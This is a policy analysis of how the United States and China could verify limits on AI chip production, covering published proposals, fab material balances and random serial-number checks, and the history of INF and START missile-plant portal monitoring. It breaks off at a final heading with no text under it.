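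Their best precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors tour a chemical plant, draw up an inspection plan, examine the site and review its records. The main weakness they identify is that a state could conceal manufacturing capacity, because inspectors can visit only the plants they know about.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives the most encouraging assessment. They suggest reading it as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could verify a bilateral agreement, and they rate the feasibility of dozens of methods. They give physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs the top rating, "High", and estimate that these would take less than a year to design and implement. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a plant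 has its declared capacity and that it makes and ships nothing unauthorized.

The rating is reasonable because fab inspections need no new chip hardware, which would take years to develop and spread, and because fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, by Scher and Thiergart's count. But "High" means only that they know of no major technological obstacle. All their ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call these assumptions very optimistic, and they made their estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them. "Less than a year" is therefore a guess about how long the work would take once both governments badly wanted it done. A US–China agreement would also have to cover more than 20 plants, since China alone may have 20 or 30 sites.

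Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about tracking raw materials and components, which they rate "Medium" and expect to take one to three years. They doubt raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This weakens the purchase checks in Baker's scheme, at least for materials. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

### A draft treaty article

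Scher also wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with three colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This draft treaty, published in November 2025, creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body under it. Article VI, which covers chip production, comes closest to treaty language among these schemes.

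**Scope (paragraph 1).** The technical body coordinates monitoring at plants that make AI chips or potentially could. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of processor dies and HBM and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in a declared data center. In China, the word "potentially" could bring in the SMIC fabs that officially make 28-nanometer chips. But the draft leaves the definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip plant, and all the monitoring methods, to an unwritten annex.

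MIRI's notes explain why monitoring methods are hard to specify. Inspectors under the 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty could weigh trucks and x-ray some of them, but the outside of a chip reveals little about what it does. Elsewhere the notes describe AI chips as easy to distinguish from phone chips, partly by their large HBM capacity. A test based on HBM capacity would miss the Huawei chips that use slower memory.

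**Halt (paragraph 2).** If monitoring at a plant is not feasible or has not begun, the plant must stop making AI chips until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. This would give the host a strong reason to admit inspectors quickly. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, that would let Washington keep SMIC's AI lines closed, or Beijing keep TSMC's Arizona fab from making AI chips, by vetoing the declaration. If both governments did this, the US side would have more production to lose.

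**Closure and trade (paragraphs 3 to 6).** A plant leaves the system once the technical body has overseen its closure or conversion. Members can normally sell AI chips to one another, with tracking. Sales of the equipment that makes AI chips need the Council's consensus, even within one country. China would therefore need American approval for lithography machines from ASML, and it could block new machines for TSMC in Arizona.

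Paragraph 7 allows the Council to limit total annual production of AI chips so that no state can build enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. The limit should leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly. Both governments would have to approve it, and Article VI has no rule for dividing it between them. A split in proportion to current output would preserve an American advantage of roughly 25 to one. Equal shares would either force the US side to stop most of its production or let China expand enormously. A separate article restricts research on better chip manufacturing, which would tend to keep Chinese fabs a generation or more behind.

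Article V covers existing stocks and gives each party 120 days to register its larger groups of AI chips. The missing definitions would determine whether this includes unpackaged dies. Article V also treats defective chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. If this applied to fabs, where perhaps half the dies fail, inspectors would have to supervise the destruction of a lot of scrap.

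The notes describe a simpler fallback if monitoring proves impossible, which is a ban on all new AI chips. A ban would remove the need to follow each chip to a data center. But inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to confirm that no AI chips were being made there, so the problem of false labels would remain.

### What the proposals have in common

Koopmanschap and Barten compared MIRI's draft with seven other proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Only three of the eight include fab inspections: Wasil and colleagues' proposal, Scher and Thiergart's proposal, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by researchers from Oxford and about twenty other institutions. Six include tracking of chip production, two production caps, and seven a registry of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten list MIRI's draft as including tracking and caps but not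 inspections, probably because it never says how the monitoring would work.

Only the Oxford-led report and Scher and Thiergart's report combine fab inspections with production tracking. A reciprocal system would need both, because inspectors can confirm on a visit what a plant is able to make but need continuous records to determine what it made over a year. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals overall focus more on keeping monitored data centers compliant than on new and hidden chips.

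They are confident that governments could control new chips, but they are judging only technical feasibility, and they acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before any technical limit does. They do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement or say who would run the system.

A dozen Chinese and Western researchers have since addressed verification between the US and China in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24. They argue that the two countries should turn their goals for AI into concrete claims that can be checked. A fab's declared output would be such a claim. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification tools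 that both trust.

They think finding an arrangement that both governments would accept will take more research and testing, and discussions with public authorities and people in the industry. This is more cautious than Scher and Thiergart's "less than a year", and probably more realistic for chip plants, whose owners have secrets to protect and would have to cooperate.

### Who would inspect

The schemes differ most on whose inspectors would enter the plants. In Baker's scheme, states report to an international organization. Wasil and colleagues allow for either national or international inspectors. Scher and Thiergart refer to a central verifier, although they have a bilateral agreement in mind. In MIRI's draft, the technical body coordinates monitoring while the United States and China each carry out their own verification in parallel. MIRI argues that this would give each government the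 assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible.

Past treaties offer some guidance. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzes an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Inspectors from international organizations appeared in 4.9% of bilateral cases and 47.4% of multilateral ones.

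These percentages are based on small numbers. If every mechanism was either bilateral or multilateral, the only split of the 99 that fits them is 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of them with institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of them with institutional inspectors. All the bilateral treaties the article names were between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the 95% may largely reflect the habits of those two governments.

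A US–China agreement would not fit neatly into either group. It would have two principal parties, which favors mutual inspection, but most of the plants on the US side are in Taiwan and South Korea. The two governments could agree to admit American inspectors to plants in Shanghai and Chinese inspectors to plants in Phoenix. South Korea, if it were not a party, might accept an international team more readily than a Chinese one.

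A government is likely to trust its own inspectors most, but the host has the most reason to suspect them of spying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think findings from a neutral organization would be harder to dismiss as political. Such organizations have also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, and that experience would suit a system built around instruments at plants. But they would struggle to recruit. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fab inspectors would need expertise in chip manufacturing instead, and the article gives no salaries for that field.

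The article favors a new organization for a *multilateral* AI treaty, which would rely first on continuous monitoring and inspect sites when something looked wrong. Anomalies in the data would trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have tended not to request them when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. MIRI's draft has a version of this problem because the Council approves challenge inspections, so a suspected superpower would have a say in whether one took place.

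A mixed system seems the most workable for chip plants. National inspectors would cover plants in the United States and China, and an international body would cover plants elsewhere and handle the shared records. MIRI's structure is similar. It would still be awkward if the two kinds of inspectors had different access, since China's own inspectors might be able to enter one fab in Arizona while a slower international body handled nearly all the important plants in Taiwan.

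### Unequal starting knowledge

These schemes generally give both governments the same duties and the same rights to check. But several of their methods depend on outside information and would be more useful to the side that had it. None of the schemes covers in detail what happens when one side already knows much more than the other.

An equal right to challenge inspections at chip plants would favor whichever government had better intelligence about the other's undeclared fabs, because somebody has to suspect a site before inspectors can visit it. According to Baker's review of nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

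Purchase checks would be unequal in a different way, because foreign toolmakers' records already show what they sold to Chinese fabs. American inspectors would mainly learn what those fabs had bought from Chinese suppliers, while China could learn for the first time exactly which machines TSMC or Intel had bought.

The schemes also do not specify how large a discrepancy would count as cheating. For a rough calculation about data centers, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. On Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, that is 0.2% to 1.7% of Nvidia's output and 0.7% to 6.7% of Huawei's. Inspectors would have to count about four times as accurately on the US side to catch the same number of missing chips. The gap widens if the agreement counts computing power rather than chips, because each Nvidia chip has several times the capacity of a Huawei one.

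Finally, an agreement could reduce what each side knows from other sources. Arms control treaties guarded against this. The Uppsala database lists ten clauses that ban interfering with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven that ban concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A similar clause for chips might also have to protect public sources, by stopping governments from withdrawing trade data or telling companies to publish less. MIRI's draft protects satellites, cyber operations and other state intelligence gathering, but public sources make American production so easy to estimate.

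## Checking a production declaration, from wafer to finished package

The published schemes would have governments track chip production, but give little detail on what a plant would report or how inspectors would check it. One month's output from an imagined plant shows the difficulties. Its fab and packaging hall share a site and make a single product, an AI chip with two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks, like Nvidia's Blackwell. In January the fab starts 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each. Sixty is slightly low for dies of that size, since *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives 72 H100 dies per wafer.

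### Six places to count

The wafers spend about three months in the fab. Technicians then test each die with fine probes, saw the wafers apart and sort the dies, which takes one to four weeks by Epoch AI's estimate. Packaging, assembly and final testing take roughly another eight weeks, so the January wafers leave the site as chips in June.

Inspectors could follow the batch with sealed counters, which are tamper-evident devices that report only how many items pass a point. The illustrative layout below assumes that the fab ruins no wafers, 60% of dies work and 95% of packages work.

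| Point | What the plant declares | Where the counter sits | January batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer entry | Blank wafers started | Hatch where wafers enter the fab | 10,000 |
| Wafer exit | Finished wafers, by product | Every route out of the fab | 10,000 |
| Die sorting | Working and failed dies | Output trays of the sorting machine | 360,000 working, 240,000 failed |
| Memory delivery | HBM stacks received and used | Goods entrance of the packaging hall | 1,360,000 used |
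| Package exit | Finished chips, with serial numbers | Door after final testing | 161,500 |
| Scrap | Failed dies and failed packages | Entrance to a locked scrap store | 240,000 dies, 8,500 packages |

Counters at a fab's outside doors would miss wafers that leave by another route. SMIC has two fabs joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack a Mole Chinese Companies*. They operate as one fab, but American regulators treat them as two and have blacklisted one of them. An agreement could require a counter on the track or define the pair as a single plant.

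### The material balance

A material balance is a check that what entered a plant equals what left it plus stock and scrap. For processor dies it has two halves:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

working dies = dies in finished packages + dies in failed packages + dies added to stock

In the example, 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each and a 60% yield give 360,000 working dies. The plant puts 340,000 of them into 170,000 packages and keeps 20,000 in stock. Testing rejects 8,500 packages containing 17,000 dies, leaving 161,500 good packages containing 323,000. The dies in good packages, rejected packages and stock add up to the original total (323,000 + 17,000 + 20,000 = 360,000).

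Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate how many wafers AI chips consume. It divides the number of finished chips by the product of dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. With two dies per chip, the 161,500 chips here account for 9,444 wafers, and the dies in stock account for the other 556.

The balance would rarely close over a calendar month because of this long delay between wafer and chip. At this rate, the packaging hall would hold more than 300,000 unfinished packages at any time, nearly two months' output. Inspectors could balance each batch separately, using the batch numbers that fabs already track wafers with. They would still need to count everything on site occasionally. Baker notes that such a count at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks and tends to require a shutdown, which a chipmaker would strongly resist.

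### Why yield matters so much

Suppose the plant's true yield is 65% but it declares 60%. It has 30,000 more working dies than it declares, records them as failures and sends them to a hidden packaging line. The declared numbers still add up. The counter on the sorting machine doesn't expose this, because it only measures how many dies are in the "failed" tray, not whether they failed, and the plant controls the tester that puts them there.

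Those 30,000 dies are enough for 15,000 chips a month. After packaging losses of 5%, the plant could hide about 171,000 chips a year. If each matched a B300, together they would have more computing power than the Institute for Progress's highest estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

An inspector could not reject the 60% yield figure as implausible. Epoch AI gives 50–85% as the typical range for advanced processes, and outside estimates for Chinese chips differ by more than five points even for the same product. In February 2025, Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cited a Financial Times report that the chip's yield had reached nearly 40%. Three months later, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* cited an estimate of about 30% from the bank Mizuho. Part of the difference may come from definitions,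 since a yield can refer to single dies or to finished chips.

Yields also change, so a plant could cheat by continuing to declare last year's yield. Huawei was aiming for 60%, according to Tsai and Li. If the hypothetical plant improved its yield from 40% to 60% but still declared 40%, it would gain 120,000 unreported dies a month.

Could inspectors calculate the yield themselves? If the plant also makes phone chips on the same process, their yield gives an idea of how many defects the process leaves. Epoch AI works through a case in which 70% of Huawei's phone dies, at 137 square millimeters each, come out working. With defects scattered evenly, a die of 800 square millimeters would then yield 12%. But real defects tend to cluster, which spares more of the large dies. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a yield model that allows for this. In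 its standard form,

$Y = (1 + AD/\alpha)^{-\alpha}$

where *A* is die area, *D* is defect density and a smaller *α* means more clustering. With *α* at 2, the same phone yield implies 22% for the large die. The calculation might expose a wild misstatement, but here it leaves a ten-point range.

The declared yield also depends on what counts as a working die. Designers include spare circuits so that a die with a defect can still be sold. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four out of five dies from the Chinese designer Cambricon miss their targets, sometimes for speed or voltage, and that some of the rejects could go into lesser products. A government building a secret data center might accept slow dies. If even a quarter of those rejects were usable, the plant would have twice as many usable dies as its declared yield implied.

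### Counting without relying on yield

The simplest remedy is to count finished packages. Inspectors don't need to know the yield to count the 161,500 finished chips, so the package count should be the main number in a declaration. But it misses dies that leave the site before packaging, which is how the plant in the example cheats.

Counting memory makes those dies harder to use. The 15,000 hidden chips would need 120,000 HBM stacks a month, about 9% more than the plant declares. If inspectors had a reliable count of memory production and opening stocks, the hidden packaging line would have to rely on smuggled stacks.

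Some evidence suggests that a memory balance can detect a large diversion. Epoch AI estimated the world's HBM supply and subtracted what four big American chip designers used. The remainder jumped to 36% of supply, or about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, then fell to 15% the next quarter. The jump coincided with China's stockpiling before American export controls took effect. Samsung's reported shipments to China in December alone were probably worth $1.3–1.7 billion. But Epoch already knew about the stockpiling when it interpreted the number, and it warns that its quarterly remainders also include unused stock and estimation errors. Declared counts would be more precise, but they would still miss any hidden chips that used slower memory, like Huawei's 950PR.

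The strongest remedy is to take custody of the scrap. If the plant must hand over every failed die, inspectors can balance all the dies, working or not:

wafers × dies per wafer = dies in packages + dies added to stock + failed dies in custody

The equation no longer depends on yield. In the example, the plant would have to present 240,000 failed dies, but after diverting 30,000 good ones it would have only 210,000. The failed dies would be easy to store, since 240,000 dies of 800 square millimeters weigh about 350 kilograms at full wafer thickness. The 30,000 missing dies would weigh about 43 kilograms, which also makes them easier to smuggle.

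Custody has to include failed packages, which are more valuable to a cheat because they already contain processors and memory. Epoch AI puts yields for the more mature version of TSMC's packaging at 95–99%. A plant that achieved 99% and declared 95% could keep 6,800 complete chips a month. It could hide even more when packages have more parts, because each attachment can fail. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes that 99% of attachments succeed. A package with two processors and eight memory stacks has ten attachments, so its yield would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Raising the success rate to 99.5% per attachment would raise the package yield by almost five points, to about 95%.

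Scrap custody also reveals a plant's yield, which companies guard because it shows their costs and how well they have mastered a process. If a plant started 600,000 dies and scrapped 240,000, for example, its yield was 60%. Counters that report separate totals for wafers and scrap would disclose this figure. A better device would collect the totals internally and report only whether they balance, if both governments could trust it.

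### Checking serial numbers at random

Once chips have left the plant, inspectors can check that they are still where the owner says they are. In a procedure that Baker takes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), inspectors choose serial numbers at random from a site's declared list, and the operator must show them those chips. Shavit's own sampling equation is about catching forbidden AI training runs by examining data saved from chips. Baker's version gives the number of chips to examine each year:

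$n = F \cdot \dfrac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-M/N)}$

*N* is the number of declared chips, *M* is the number missing, *p* is the desired probability of finding at least one missing chip, and *F* is how many times a year the inspectors repeat the exercise.

The formula comes from the chance that no check finds a missing chip. If 1% of chips are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of landing on one that is present, so the chance that *n* checks all do so is 0.99ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *n* = log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07. About 298 checks therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The imagined plant makes 1.94 million chips a year, so if 19,400 were missing, even so few checks would probably detect the loss.

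The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, so a fixed number of missing chips takes more checks to find in a larger stock. Epoch AI estimates 2026 output at 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Inspectors looking for 10,000 missing chips would need about 450 checks for Huawei and 1,770 for Nvidia. Baker considered a much harder case, with 100,000 chips missing from 2.5 billion, and calculated that inspectors would need only 58,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection.

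Other proposals use random checks in slightly different ways.

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would audit a chip register at random, from fabs to data centers, and hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. It argues that inspectors need not check every chip, because a data center for frontier training needs so many.
- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have owners send selected chips to American officials at short notice, which avoids visits to data centers. This plan is for enforcing US export rules and needs a central register of serial numbers. Between rivals it would be harder, because each government would be handing its chips to the other to study.

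One missing chip is weak evidence of cheating. If honest companies lose track of one chip in a thousand, 298 checks will turn up at least one missing chip about a quarter of the time. Inspectors would need to follow up each case and look at how many chips were missing. They would also need serial numbers that are hard to copy, or an operator could present one chip twice. Baker suggests requiring storage sites to hold chips for a minimum time before moving them, so that a site can't always answer that it has just shipped the chip in question.

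Sampling from a declared list cannot detect a chip that was never on it. Chips made from the 30,000 hidden dies have no declared serial numbers, so inspectors could check every number on the list and find nothing wrong. To search for undeclared chips, inspectors instead pick a chip they find in a server room and check whether its number is on the list. This catches hidden chips only at sites the inspectors enter, so random checks cannot replace the material balance at the plant.

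The same formula applies to scrap. If the plant replaced its 30,000 diverted dies with dummies, one in eight of the 240,000 "failed" dies would be fake, and 23 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The plant might instead substitute real failed dies saved from before the agreement, so inspectors would want the opening count of stocks to include old scrap.

### Phone chips, shared dies and repairs

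Few fabs make just one product. SMIC's advanced lines make phone processors as well as Huawei's AI dies, which need only a small share of the lines' capacity, so small labeling errors matter. SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC is 45,000 advanced wafers a month. If the company labeled 1% of them as phone wafers when they carried dies for Huawei's Ascend 950, those 450 wafers would hold about 63,000 dies. If half of the dies worked, they would be enough for about 15,700 two-die chips a month, slightly more than the imagined plant hid by misstating its yield.

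The remedy is to include all wafers in the balance, even those for phones, and to examine a random sample as they leave the fab. Detecting a 1% mislabeling rate would again take about 298 checks. An instrument could distinguish a 137-square-millimeter phone die from a 400-square-millimeter Ascend die by measuring the grid spacing on each wafer, without reading the circuit. This would not work if designers split AI processors into phone-sized pieces. Inspectors could not rely on the foundry's production records alone, because foundries have had substantial trouble detecting when customers misstate a design's performance, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

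A declaration would have to give the number of both dies and finished packages for each chip model, because some models use more dies than others. Huawei can use the same die in the 910B or the 910C, and TechNode describes the 910C as two 910Bs combined. A million dies could therefore become a million of the weaker 910B or half a million of the stronger 910C. Product names can also confuse the count. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia announced one server system as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

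Repairs also inflate the count at the package exit, because a chip that comes back for retesting passes the counter twice. Two-way counters combined with serial numbers would fix this. A more serious problem is that an owner could report a working chip as broken, receive a replacement and keep both, so replaced chips should go into custody with the scrap.

### Converting between Chinese and American chips

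If an agreement limits total computing power, the governments also need a common unit for different chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. By this measure, an Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100. The older 910C does not support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead and gets about 0.8. Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s, or roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents in total.

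Peak speed is easy to compare, but it doesn't account for memory, software or the network between chips. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, limits some AI work more than arithmetic speed does. One B300 equals almost seven Ascend 950s in peak speed on 4-bit numbers, but in memory bandwidth it equals only two of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, or five of the 950PR.

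The choice between these measures would be a serious negotiating issue. Equal limits on peak 4-bit speed would let China make nearly seven 950DTs for every American B300, while equal limits on bandwidth would let it make two. Beijing would presumably argue for peak speed and Washington for bandwidth. Beijing could add that even peak speed overstates its chips' performance, since Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes them slower in practice.

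The conversion rate would also matter for small holdings. MIRI's draft treaty bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At Epoch's rates, an unmonitored office could have up to 31 Ascend 950s or 19 910Cs, but only 16 H100s and even fewer B300s.

Plants should declare the number of dies and packages for each model, and the governments should convert those numbers into H100-equivalents afterwards. Inspectors can count dies and packages, but an H100-equivalent depends on a formula that the two sides may want to revise with every new generation of chips.

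## Missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna, 1988–2001

The counters in the previous section would sit inside the plant, but the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missile plants from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants, where they could patrol the fence but not enter. This monitoring could run day and night for up to 13 years.

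American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, on July 2, 1988. Soviet inspectors landed in Utah the same day to monitor a rocket motor plant in Magna.

### Why these two plants

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in a history of the inspections, the two missiles' first stages looked alike, and both missiles left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 3.07 meters long, against 2.87 for the SS-20. American inspectors had to detect this 20-centimeter difference while the missile was inside a closed canister.

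Magna posed no such puzzle. Hercules Plant No. 1 had made motors for the American Pershing II, which was also banned, but production stopped in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from the same history. Washington opened the plant for reciprocity, because the treaty required a country that made no lookalike missile to accept inspectors at a former production plant instead. After the second year, both sides would lose their monitoring rights if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a lookalike, so the Soviet right to stay in Utah depended on what the Soviet Union made at Votkinsk.

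### What happened at the gate

The treaty's inspection protocol, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, set the basic rules. The two governments filled in the details in December 1989, in a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. At Votkinsk, the procedure worked like this:

1. All large vehicles had to leave through one main gate, the portal, which had a road and a rail line. A plant could have at most two other exits, with sensors on each. Votkinsk had none in use.
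2. The plant told inspectors about any large shipment at least 30 minutes ahead and declared whether it contained a missile.
3. Inspectors measured departing vehicles and let anything shorter than 14 meters go. The protocol also allowed them to weigh vehicles, but the memorandum dropped weighing at both plants.
4. If a longer vehicle supposedly held no missile, they looked inside. The Soviet side had to prove that any large container was innocent.
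5. If the vehicle did hold a missile, they measured its canister and x-rayed part of it.
6. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look at the missile.

Every month, the inspectors reported how many missile shipments had left, and both sides signed the report.

The memorandum restricted the X-ray image to the cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other. Soviet officials placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam fell. If the image extended beyond the agreed zone, the Americans had to erase it and start again. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimeters, so the 20-centimeter difference between the missiles took up about 28 pixels. This resolution was enough to tell the missiles apart, but probably too coarse to show much of the design's fine detail.

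Soviet inspectors at Magna had more traffic to check and simpler tools than the American inspectors at Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. For more than a year, the inspectors relied on their eyes, a tape measure and a measuring rod. From late 1989, they could look inside any vehicle large enough to carry cargo at least 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter.

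The protocol let inspectors travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant, for leisure only, with permission and usually an escort. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse on the American team, wrote in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave, and the Soviet side often refused. The Soviet team had apartments in a suburb and spoke at local clubs, but its members always had escorts and could not visit private homes.

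### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was the last piece of equipment to arrive. The Americans declared it ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials disagreed. They raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. Lifflander (2015), a former inspector, adds in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that they also worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what the images might reveal about its design.

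On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to hold the car in a building at the American compound while their governments talked. The Soviet Defense Ministry was fining the factory for late delivery. Lifflander recalls that the fines reached $27,000 and that Soviet officials asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

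On March 9 the Soviet side announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander objected and used his right to have the canister opened. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, which pointed to an SS-25. Two more missiles left the same day after manual checks but no scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days, the experts agreed on technical and operating changes that addressed the Soviet concerns and kept the scans the treaty allowed. CargoScan was running by the end of March.

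Lifflander says Washington officially classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation. The right to open canisters probably helped keep the response mild, because it gave the Americans another way to identify the first missile.

A chip agreement would need a similar fallback for days when a counter fails or the two sides disagree about it. The fallback would have to be quick, because the hypothetical plant in the previous section would finish about 43,000 chips in eight days.

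Inspectors with tape measures were at work seven months after the signing, but the X-ray machine took 27 months. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that fab monitoring would take less than a year to set up is therefore plausible for inspectors at a gate, but looks optimistic for any instrument that measures something secret.

### What each side learned, and why both agreed

American inspectors at Votkinsk counted the large missiles leaving a busy plant and got good evidence that none was an SS-20. Soviet inspectors at Magna confirmed that the plant, which had already stopped making Pershing motors, had not resumed. Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, calls the American task "slightly more complicated", which is true of the work but understates the difference in what the two sides learned.

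Soviet inspectors could look directly at every large rocket stage that left Magna, because the plant had no X-ray machine. The Americans at Votkinsk normally saw only an X-ray of part of each missile, and could open just eight canisters a year.

The American side "particularly" insisted on portal monitoring, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The Soviet Union had refused on-site inspectors for decades because it feared they would spy, according to the magazine The American Conservative. But by 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev's government was rethinking its military policy and would accept unequal terms if it thought a treaty served Soviet interests. Soviet negotiators themselves proposed the measuring and imaging equipment at Votkinsk. They had already told the Americans that SS-25 production would continue, so they may have thought they had to accept inspectors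 to keep that line open.

Participants also stressed trust. When the American compound opened in June 1989, Ambassador Jack Matlock said that carrying out one treaty conscientiously builds trust that helps with other disputes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lifflander credits leaders who believed that war was unacceptable. Both men were invested in the treaty's success, but portal monitoring did continue for another eleven years after the 1990 dispute, which supports their view.

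Equal rights also helped with everyday problems, because each government knew that the way it treated foreign inspectors would affect its own team abroad. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of the same history, describes reciprocal treatment as a significant issue in the first weeks. When the American commanders at Votkinsk were back in the United States, they often flew to Magna to see how the Soviet team was doing.

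### START and the end of plant monitoring

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles. Under it, American monitors at Votkinsk had to count the permitted missiles Russia was making. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that the aim was to stop either side from secretly building up mobile missiles, which are designed to be hard to find. This task is closer to monitoring AI chips, which would also be legal to make and hard to find afterwards.

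The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the treaty, let monitors confirm the number and type of missiles leaving and read a unique identifier on each mobile missile, but monitors could no longer x-ray the missiles. If the plant declared that a vehicle held no missile, the host could often choose whether monitors measured it, weighed it or looked inside.

START monitoring began at Votkinsk in January 1995 and ran briefly at Pavlograd in Ukraine. Russia had the right to a station at Promontory, Utah, where a contractor assembled the Peacekeeper missile. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, that right ended in April 2001, a year after Washington gave notice that production had stopped. INF monitoring ended at Votkinsk and Magna in May 2001. For the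 next eight years, Americans counted missiles at Votkinsk under START while Russia had no such post in the United States.

The last American monitors left on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. Its successor, New START, had no permanent plant monitoring.

- Both governments wanted something simpler. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* cites cost, complexity, better relations and new limits that needed different checks. The service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* adds that parts of the old treaty had begun to interfere with military programs on both sides.
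- The Bush administration had left Votkinsk out of its 2008 proposal. Paula DeSutter, the official who sent it to Moscow, told The Washington Times (2009) that her team did not plan to limit missiles and so did not need to count them all. Obama officials said they were stuck with that decision, which DeSutter denied.
- Russia objected. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quotes a source who said Moscow insisted on keeping plant monitoring out of the new treaty.

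DeSutter's reason no longer applied once the Obama administration decided to limit missiles as well as warheads, and she said it would then have made sense to keep monitoring Votkinsk. Russia's objection therefore seems the better explanation for why monitoring ended. The imbalance since 2001 probably contributed to that objection, because Russia had no monitoring post of its own to lose.

New START relied on data exchanges and inspections of bases and storage sites. In the treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17. Critics doubted that these measures were enough. One Republican aide told The Washington Times that nobody can count mobile missiles from space. AI chips would be even harder to count because, unlike missiles, they don't all go to military bases.

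### Could inspectors do this at a chip plant?

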